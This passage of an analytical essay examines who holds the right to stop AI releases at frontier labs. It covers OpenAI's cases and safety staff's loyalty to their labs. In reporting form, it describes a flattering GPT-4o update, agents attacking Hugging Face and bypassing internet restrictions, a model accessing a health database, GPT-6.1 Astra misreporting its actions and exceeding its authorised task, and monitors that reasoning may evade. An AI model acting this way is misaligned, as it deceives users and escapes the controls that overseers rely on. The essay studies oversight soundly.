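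Written thresholds could narrow these disputes, but the existing ones are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". An executive and an evaluator can both apply such a threshold honestly and still disagree about whether a model meets it.

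The public cases that test these ideas best all come from OpenAI, which has disclosed more and had more leaks than its competitors.

### The joint safety board with Microsoft

Before November 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Formally, this was a strong right to stop a release, because neither company could approve a major one alone.

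Daniel Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the safety board. Employees believed that the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Roose reported that Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model in the test. Microsoft later corrected itself, saying that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them afterwards.

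Two other accounts are harder to check. Both come from *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman. In the first, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one. In the second, Altman told Mira Murati that the company's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this.

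OpenAI disputes the wider story that these episodes support. After Altman's dismissal and return, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the company. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the review had found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. This finding is about the directors' motives and does not settle whether anyone misinformed them about approvals.

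In the India test, the joint board had the right to stop the release, while Microsoft's product staff knew what they were about to run. The test went ahead before the case reached the board, so the staff did not have to win an argument about risk, and the board's approval came too late to affect the test. Aghion and Tirole's model does not cover this failure, because it assumes that both sides know there is a decision to make.

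A technical control can prevent an unapproved release better than a committee can. If nobody can serve a model to users until the system has a record of approval, a product team has to go to the committee or deliberately break the control. The joint board seems to have relied on people to bring cases to it, so a manager in a hurry could decide that a small test did not count as a release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

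In the next case the warning reached the people deciding on the release, but it was the weakest evidence they had. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans, and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained the mistake a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

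Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. The people in charge of the launch went by the positive signals from users, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

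Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify, from soft information, which it has to take on trust. The testers had soft information and the release team had hard numbers. This makes little difference in Aghion and Tirole's model, because uninformed leaders accept a suggestion they cannot verify. But OpenAI's leaders did not consider themselves uninformed, because they had measurements. OpenAI had added a reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward flattery. A trial that measures whether users like the AI model has the same bias, so it will not show that the model pleases them too much.

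The leaders then learned from the launch itself. Users posted examples of the flattery over the weekend, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began the full withdrawal on Monday. Once the people with the formal right to stop the release were convinced, they used it within days.

A lab cannot count on its leaders to withdraw a release over milder faults. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where an agent can act without approval and the principal can reverse the decision later at a cost. She does so only when the loss from letting it stand is large. Suppose that withdrawing an update costs a lab 10, counting engineering time and annoyed customers, while leaving a fault in place costs either 4 or 20. The leaders will withdraw the update if the fault costs 20 but tolerate the fault if it costs 4. If repairing it before launch had cost 2, they would have done so in either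 case.

OpenAI changed its launch rules in response. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block a launch over deception, unreliability, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) or personality problems. It said it would act on qualitative signals of these problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned more hands-on testing and a new evaluation for sycophancy.

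Under the change, executives can no longer dismiss a tester's impression because it lacks a number. It will also cause some unnecessary delays. If testers object to four updates in a year and are right about two, blocking all four prevents two bad launches and delays two good ones. OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour, so testers can make a stronger case against a launch but still have no power to veto it.

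### The training pauses of August and September 2026

When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped its most capable models from working on research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned run. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August.

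OpenAI has not said who ordered the August pause, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported it. He told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down", in remarks that thezvi quoted. Heath reported that unreleased models had shown "various degrees of misalignment". The leaders therefore had the formal right, the information and the wish to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that they had lacked some of that information before the attack.

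The pause slowed the affected projects much more than it slowed the company as a whole. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment jobs into the secure environments before other work. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted that class of model further. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

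These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the jobs that OpenAI analysed. For every 100 units used before the change, Astra-class use fell from roughly 25 to 10, and other models' use rose from roughly 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI treats this as evidence that it can adapt to new controls, which is reasonable, because moving people and computers to safer work is better than leaving them idle. But a right to stop one run is much narrower than control over the computing budget. A safety team could get its way on every decision about Astra and still have no influence on what the company trained with the freed computing.

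According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, staff halted the September run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, and the company introduced its central stop system, Control Room, in November. The run had not stopped automatically as expected, which left people unsure whether it should have stopped at all. Staff who expect an automatic halt may take its absence as a sign that the run can continue. In that situation, a rule that one named person must pause the run is stronger than a rule that three teams "are expected to" pause it.

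A researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop through OpenAI's Control Room, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This gives the formal right to people much lower in the company than those who decide on launches. OpenAI has published no figures on how often anyone uses the system or how many stops were false alarms. Those figures would help to show whether researchers feel free to halt a colleague's work.

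OpenAI's rules now favour stopping when nobody is sure, whereas an ordinary launch schedule favours going ahead. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that research jobs in which models act as agents need an approved safety case before they can run, and that if the system itself fails, it refuses every request for model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the same precaution. The 30-minute rule for alerts works in a similar way. Under these rules, safety staff do not have to persuade a busy executive before anything is stopped.

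A written safety case helped in September for a related reason. OpenAI's case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When the model did reach it, the company could see that its argument for continuing had failed, regardless of how serious anyone thought the harm was. OpenAI planned to keep the wider halt in place until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system by attacking it again. It also gave up training that model, even though the reward signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

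All of this depends on what the monitors can detect. They rely partly on models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what a model is doing, according to other research cited by Fortune (2026), including work by Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. If that design fails, a researcher with the right to stop a release could see no reason to use it.

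### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The new model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

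The chief executive or a designee had the formal right to approve the launch, but the researchers who tested the model had the information about it. Unlike the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o, these researchers had measurements, and the release did not go ahead.

OpenAI's stated reasons for cancelling the release suggest that safety staff had influence inside the company. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. These are alignment failures, which a commercial team might have called quirks to fix after launch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model also gave up less often when a task became hard, an improvement that customers would notice. The cancellation came just before OpenAI's annual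 developer conference, an awkward time to have one less product to show.

Critics of OpenAI's merger of safety and research had predicted that safety staff would have less leverage to delay a product. After the merger, OpenAI still cancelled a launch over alignment results, which counts against the strong form of that prediction. The cancellation is weaker evidence that safety staff made the decision, because Jain may have persuaded reluctant executives or may only have announced what they had already decided.

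The case for outside pressure rests on timing. OpenAI had spent the summer disclosing incidents, and had stopped training some models only days earlier. It was reviewing its newer models' behaviour and had warned that it might find more cases. One of its experimental models had accessed a database belonging to an Australian health system. Altman had also joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. Releasing another model that exceeded its authority, this time to ChatGPT's users, would have embarrassed the company badly.

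Outside pressure can change a release decision without changing who has the right to stop the release. Suppose a launch would earn $100 million, and tests suggest a 20 per cent chance that the model will cause a serious incident. In a quiet year, the incident would cost the company $200 million, so the expected loss is $40 million and the leaders launch. After a summer of bad publicity and investigations, the same incident would cost $800 million, so the expected loss is $160 million. The leaders now shelve the model, although the safety staff have reported the same finding through the same reporting lines.

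The two explanations are therefore compatible. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, outside pressure brings the leaders' interests closer to those of the safety staff, so the leaders follow advice they might once have overruled. But they still need somebody to find the problem. Without the alignment tests, OpenAI would have had no particular reason to hold back this model, even under pressure from the press.

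OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, and in September 2026 it cancelled a model because of its testers' findings. These two cases cannot show how much the merged structure contributed to the different outcome, because too much else had changed. In the later case, the evidence was firmer, the model was more capable and the possible harm was more serious. OpenAI had also promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it was under far more scrutiny.

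The company's records would provide better evidence. If OpenAI set the required scores before the tests and the model missed them, a written gate probably had a large influence on the decision. If executives chose the standard after seeing the results, the decision depended more on their judgement, and perhaps on the mood at the time. None of the published accounts gives the scores that the model needed. If OpenAI later cancels a profitable model over a similar result, after public attention has faded, the influence of its safety staff becomes the more likely explanation.

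Shelving the release also does not determine whether OpenAI's employees use the model. A model's tendency to exceed its authority could matter more on internal systems than in a chat window.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that it was "seemingly unilateral". He argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. His point applies even if OpenAI's safety staff were decisive, because executives would still be free to reject their advice in future.

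Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which sits above management. California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure, Fortune (2025) reported. Delaware's terms give the committee a formal right to require safety measures, up to and including halting a release. Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used that right, citing confidentiality.

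Published accounts of the shelving do not attribute the decision to the committee. It may have played no part, or executives may have cancelled the launch partly because they expected the committee to refuse it. A launch cancelled for that reason would leave no refusal on record, so the lack of recorded refusals does not prove that the committee is powerless. A launch that safety staff or the committee stopped against the chief executive's wishes would be much stronger evidence of their power, but OpenAI has not disclosed one.

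## Does identifying with the lab help or hinder safety staff?

An evaluator with the right to stop a launch must also be willing to use it against colleagues she likes, at a company she may be proud of. Her organisational identification, the degree to which she defines herself as a member of the lab, could affect that willingness. Strong identification might make her object more readily because she cares what happens to the lab, or accept reassurance more readily because she shares its hopes for the model.

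### What identification means and how to measure it

Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael set out the standard account of identification in *Social Identity Theory and the Organization* (1989). They defined it as a perception of "oneness with or belongingness to" a group, so that a member feels the group's successes and failures as her own. Identifying with a group differs from sharing its values, because an engineer can care about safe AI without feeling part of any lab. It also differs from commitment to a job, because someone who stays for the sake of her career can move to a rival without losing part of who she is. Ashforth and Mael expected people to identify most with groups that are distinctive and prestigious and have obvious rivals, a description that fits the leading AI labs well.

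For *Alumni and Their Alma Mater* (1992), Mael and Ashforth surveyed nearly 300 former students of a religious college with a questionnaire that researchers still use. Respondents rate six statements from 1 to 5, including that they say "we" rather than "they" when they talk about the college and that criticism of it feels like a personal insult. Each person's score is their average rating, and researchers can replace the college with any other group.

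Suppose the evaluator in the invented lab answers 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4 about the lab, an average of 4.0, and 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 and 2 about evaluators as a profession, an average of 2.5. If the lab and her fellow evaluators disagreed about a test, she would probably feel closer to the lab. However, an employee who thinks her manager will read her answers has a reason to inflate her score for the lab.

### Four groups an evaluator can identify with

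Safety staff could identify with the lab, its safety team, a profession, or a wider cause such as preventing disasters from AI. The people they work with every day and the people who judge their work probably affect which attachment grows. The table lists the most likely attachment for each structure, though nobody seems to have measured this at an AI lab.

| Structure | Attachment that probably grows | Likely cost |
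|---|---|---|
| Department | Safety team | Engineers see her as an outsider |
| Project structure | The model programme and, through it, the lab | She loses touch with other evaluators |
| Matrix | Both the safety team and the programme | She has to choose between them in a dispute |
| Independent function | A profession or an outside standard | She hears less from the people who build the model |

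Members of a safety department can hold an unpopular view together, but executives may start to wonder whether the group is loyal to the company. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. By his own account, which thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*, the company questioned him about the team's "loyalty" before dismissing him.

People with two loyalties don't always notice when those loyalties conflict. Ashforth and Mael argued that people often keep the two separate, acting on one in some settings and the other elsewhere. For example, an evaluator could act as a strict tester on Monday and a loyal colleague in Thursday's launch meeting without ever comparing the two roles.

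Professional identification is the hardest of the four for a lab to rely on. Auditors and physicians sit exams and hold licences they can lose, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable licensing body. They do have a community that includes people from different companies. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who both later joined OpenAI, led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

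### Why a committed member might object

People take criticism better from someone they see as part of their group. In experiments for *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* (2002), Matthew Hornsey and colleagues showed people criticism of their own group, such as their country, and found that they reacted less defensively when the critic belonged to it. Hornsey and Imani found in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (2004) that people were no more receptive to outsiders with long experience of the group than to outsiders with none. A failed cyber evaluation is very different from remarks about a country, because engineers can check the result themselves. These findings matter more for evidence that is harder to check, such as a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off.

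Committed members may also be more willing to criticise their group. Psychologists had long associated strong identification with conformity, but Dominic Packer argued in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008) that this holds only while members see nothing wrong with the group's norms. His normative conflict model predicts that strongly identified members will tend to dissent when they think a norm is harming the group.

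| | Sees no harm in the norm | Thinks the norm harms the group |
|---|---|---|
| Weak identification | Follows it when that is convenient | Withdraws, or follows it for personal advantage |
| Strong identification | Follows it willingly | Objects, or follows it uneasily if objecting costs too much |

Suppose a lab's norm is never to move a launch date. An evaluator who thinks this reckless but feels little attachment to the lab can do the minimum and look for another job. A strongly attached evaluator has more reason to argue, because she will feel the lab's disgrace as her own. Packer and Alison Chasteen found support for the model in *Loyal Deviance* (2010). Strongly identified students were more willing to voice disagreement with a student norm when they thought about its harm to the group than to individuals.

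That experiment also shows a weakness in applying the argument to AI. Packer's dissenter speaks up for the group's sake, but most of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the lab. In the earlier example of an attack that costs the world $5 billion, the lab pays $500 million, so an evaluator who cares only about the lab would count a tenth of the harm. She would count all of it if she thought the lab existed partly to protect the public. A mission that staff take seriously may therefore do more for safety than general loyalty.

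### What auditors and physicians did

People can also come to see the lab and the cause as the same thing. Someone who joined because she thinks the world is safer if this lab stays ahead of its rivals can sincerely see a delayed launch as dangerous. She would not feel that anyone was pressing her to approve the launch.

The closest evidence comes from accounting. External auditors work for an audit firm but may spend months of each year at a client's offices, much as an embedded evaluator sits with the team whose model she tests. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (2007), by Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer, reports a survey of about 250 practising auditors. The survey measured how strongly each auditor identified with a particular client and with the accounting profession, and how readily they would accept the client's position in a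 dispute.

Bamber and Iyer found that auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to give way to it, while those who had more experience or identified more with their profession were less likely to do so. They surveyed each auditor only once, so identification may not have caused the difference. For example, an auditor may identify with a client because its accounts have always been sound, which is also a good reason to believe it.

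Tim Bauer addressed part of this problem with an experiment in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments* (2015). Auditors he led to identify more strongly with a client agreed with the client more, and reminding them of their professional identity weakened the effect. This is better evidence of cause, though it comes from a written case rather than an audit with a fee at stake.

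In *Effects of Organizational and Professional Identification on the Relationship Between Administrators' Social Influence and Professional Employees' Adoption of New Work Behavior* (2009), David Hekman and colleagues studied administrators' efforts to get physicians at a large American healthcare organisation to adopt a new way of working. Administrators had the most influence over physicians who identified strongly with the organisation and weakly with the medical profession, and the least over those with the opposite pattern.

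Hekman's physicians may have been wrong to resist, since a professional can reject a useful tool as easily as a harmful one. The invented evaluator, who scores 4.0 for identification with the lab and 2.5 for identification with her profession, resembles the physicians whom administrators influenced most. If a programme leader asked her for the 100-task test instead of the 500-task one, she would be more likely than most to agree.

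These studies support the worry that identifying with the lab hinders safety staff more directly than Packer's experiments support the hope that it helps, because auditors, like evaluators, have to judge work that other people want approved. But neither Bamber and Iyer nor Hekman found that people had to give up their attachment to the employer or client; the difference came from having a second attachment as well. A lab could strengthen that second attachment by letting its evaluators publish, agree on methods with their counterparts elsewhere, and spend time with them, although each of these also increases the risk of leaking confidential information.

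### When people leave, speak up or stay silent

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Leaders listen most to a member who would rather stay but could plausibly leave.

When staff can leave easily, internal criticism can weaken, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. If the three strongest critics among the invented lab's 12 specialists resign, the next launch meeting will go more smoothly without the model being any safer.

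Hirschman also explained why people may stay long after they have lost confidence. A person who leaves a government still has to live with its wars, unlike a customer who stops buying a firm's bad shoes. The worse the possible harm, the stronger the reason to stay and try to prevent it. He discussed officials under President Lyndon Johnson who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat a doubter as the official dissenter, whose objections were predictable and so could be discounted. A head of safety who objects at every launch meeting but never delays a launch may be in the same position.

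Money and contracts can keep staff silent even without deep loyalty to the lab. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had 60 days to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. If they refused, they would lose their vested equity, which was often most of what they had earned there. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and took the story to the journalist Kelsey Piper. OpenAI said it then voided those terms for all current and former employees, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). In July 2024, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could also penalise staff who spoke to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protects reports to any government agency.

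Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained in place. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

Holding equity in a lab and identifying with it would probably both lead staff to keep quiet in public, but their effects would differ in other circumstances. An evaluator who keeps quiet to protect her shares would probably still admit her doubts in an anonymous survey, and might speak publicly once she has sold them. One who identifies strongly with the lab may have no doubts to admit, and would keep defending it after selling her shares. A lab could learn a lot by comparing what its staff say anonymously with what they say in meetings.

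### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in the week before 3 October 2026, when The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and led work on the company's safety reports. Like Jan Leike two years earlier, he both left and criticised the company publicly.

He mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow more dangerous as models become more capable. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI. „Firmy budujące AI są dalece niewystarczająco ostrożne*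 reports that he called his former colleagues clever and hard-working, but said OpenAI lacked people with safety experience in aviation or nuclear power.

Robinson blamed the company's culture of confidence more than any particular rule. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that safety work there begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". This resembles the argument that identifying with a lab hinders safety staff, because staff who share the lab's confidence will expect the next problem to be fixable too. Robinson judged the company by the standards of other industries, much as a physician might judge a hospital by the standards of medicine. That is only an interpretation of his essay, and nobody measured what he identified with.

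OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. That cancellation is evidence that someone at the company can slow things down, though it doesn't refute a complaint about years of launches.

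Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026) quoted commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they held and had sold. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reported that Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. It also reported his view that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Robinson's finances would help explain why he could afford to speak, but they have no bearing on whether trial and error is a safe way to develop such models.

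Outsiders can learn little from a resignation like his about how many colleagues agree. Suppose two labs each have 200 safety staff, and at each lab four of them resign and publicly call the company reckless. Those four could be a fifth of the 20 staff who think so at one lab, and one in 25 of the 100 who think so at the other.

Outsiders can learn even less about identification from resignations, because a loyal evaluator who objected and won probably stays and says nothing in public, as does one who has talked herself out of her doubts. Packer's argument depends on examples of the first kind of evaluator, and the auditing studies suggest there are many of the second.

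Departures from more than one lab at least show that the conflict exists outside OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did not say exactly why he was leaving.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

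Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, had publicly criticised the pace of AI development while OpenAI employed them. On 11 September 2026, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Within about three weeks, OpenAI had dismissed all three.

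According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Balesni had also argued inside the company that labs should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read.

The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, the security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt of passing on the information. He was then a researcher at Redwood Research and was helping METR study the attack. The security staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages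 automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

Each of them gave a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). He said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and the researchers wrote in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

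Wang said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

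OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the three dismissed researchers that labs should keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* published their full note. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

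The company had some reason to be nervous about secrets. It fired the three researchers after an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three had also criticised the company openly for weeks without losing their jobs, which is weak evidence against criticism alone being the cause. But they say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Even Balesni said part of him hoped it was only a bad investigation combined with paranoia and lack of sleep (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Without the company's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it fired them over a breach, a misunderstanding or dissent.

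On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the lawmakers wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but Casar had already used the word "whistleblowers" on the day the news broke (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*), so their letter adds no evidence about what the researchers did.

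In their own letter of 8 October, the three wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission" and were "immensely proud" to have been on the team, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They sound like Packer's strongly identified dissenters, but they were writing to the company's board and safety committees after losing their jobs, and anyone hoping to persuade those readers would stress loyalty.

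Both sides claimed to be loyal to OpenAI. The research leaders stressed keeping its information secure, while the three stressed its mission and its ties with outside safety researchers. Someone in Korbak's job needs the trust of both the lab and the auditors, but the better he gets on with the auditors, the more suspicious he may look to security staff.

Clear rules can reduce that suspicion, because an evaluator who knows which subjects are off limits can speak freely about everything else. When Anthropic gave METR staff access to its systems, it told employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Korbak has asked companies for such rules.

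The three said that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI denies that it discourages criticism. But dismissals can have this effect whoever was right. Staff who don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three can't tell which conduct to avoid, so their safest course is to avoid outside auditors. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, said in a post quoted by 爱范儿 that he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but that the type of information mattered a great deal and OpenAI had explained too little. A count of the concerns staff raised in the months before and after the dismissals would be better evidence than either side's impressions.

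### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Wang also signed a joint statement with other lab staff in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, while thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number at 1,224. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask any lab to slow down immediately.

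Many of the people who run the labs signed the letter, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, its former Responsible Scaling Officer. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI also signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

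The letter therefore shows that concern about the pace of AI extends well beyond safety staff and the people who resign, but it is weak evidence that staff will defy their employers. The signatories blamed the competitive pressure that every company and country faces, so an employee could sign while believing that her own lab would gladly slow down if its rivals did. The wording would have suited both employees who identify strongly with their lab and those who identify mainly with the wider cause.

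Signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. thezvi thought the careful wording let people with different views sign. It is also unclear how many people were eligible to sign. If there were 20,000, the 1,171 signatories would be about 6 per cent of them, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the letter.

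In June 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published a letter that criticised the labs directly and asked them to protect people who spoke out. Only 13 people signed it, some anonymously. The 2026 letter, which executives signed, attracted about 90 times as many names. Fear of speaking out does not explain the whole gap, because opinion had shifted by 2026 and two non-profits helped organise the later letter.
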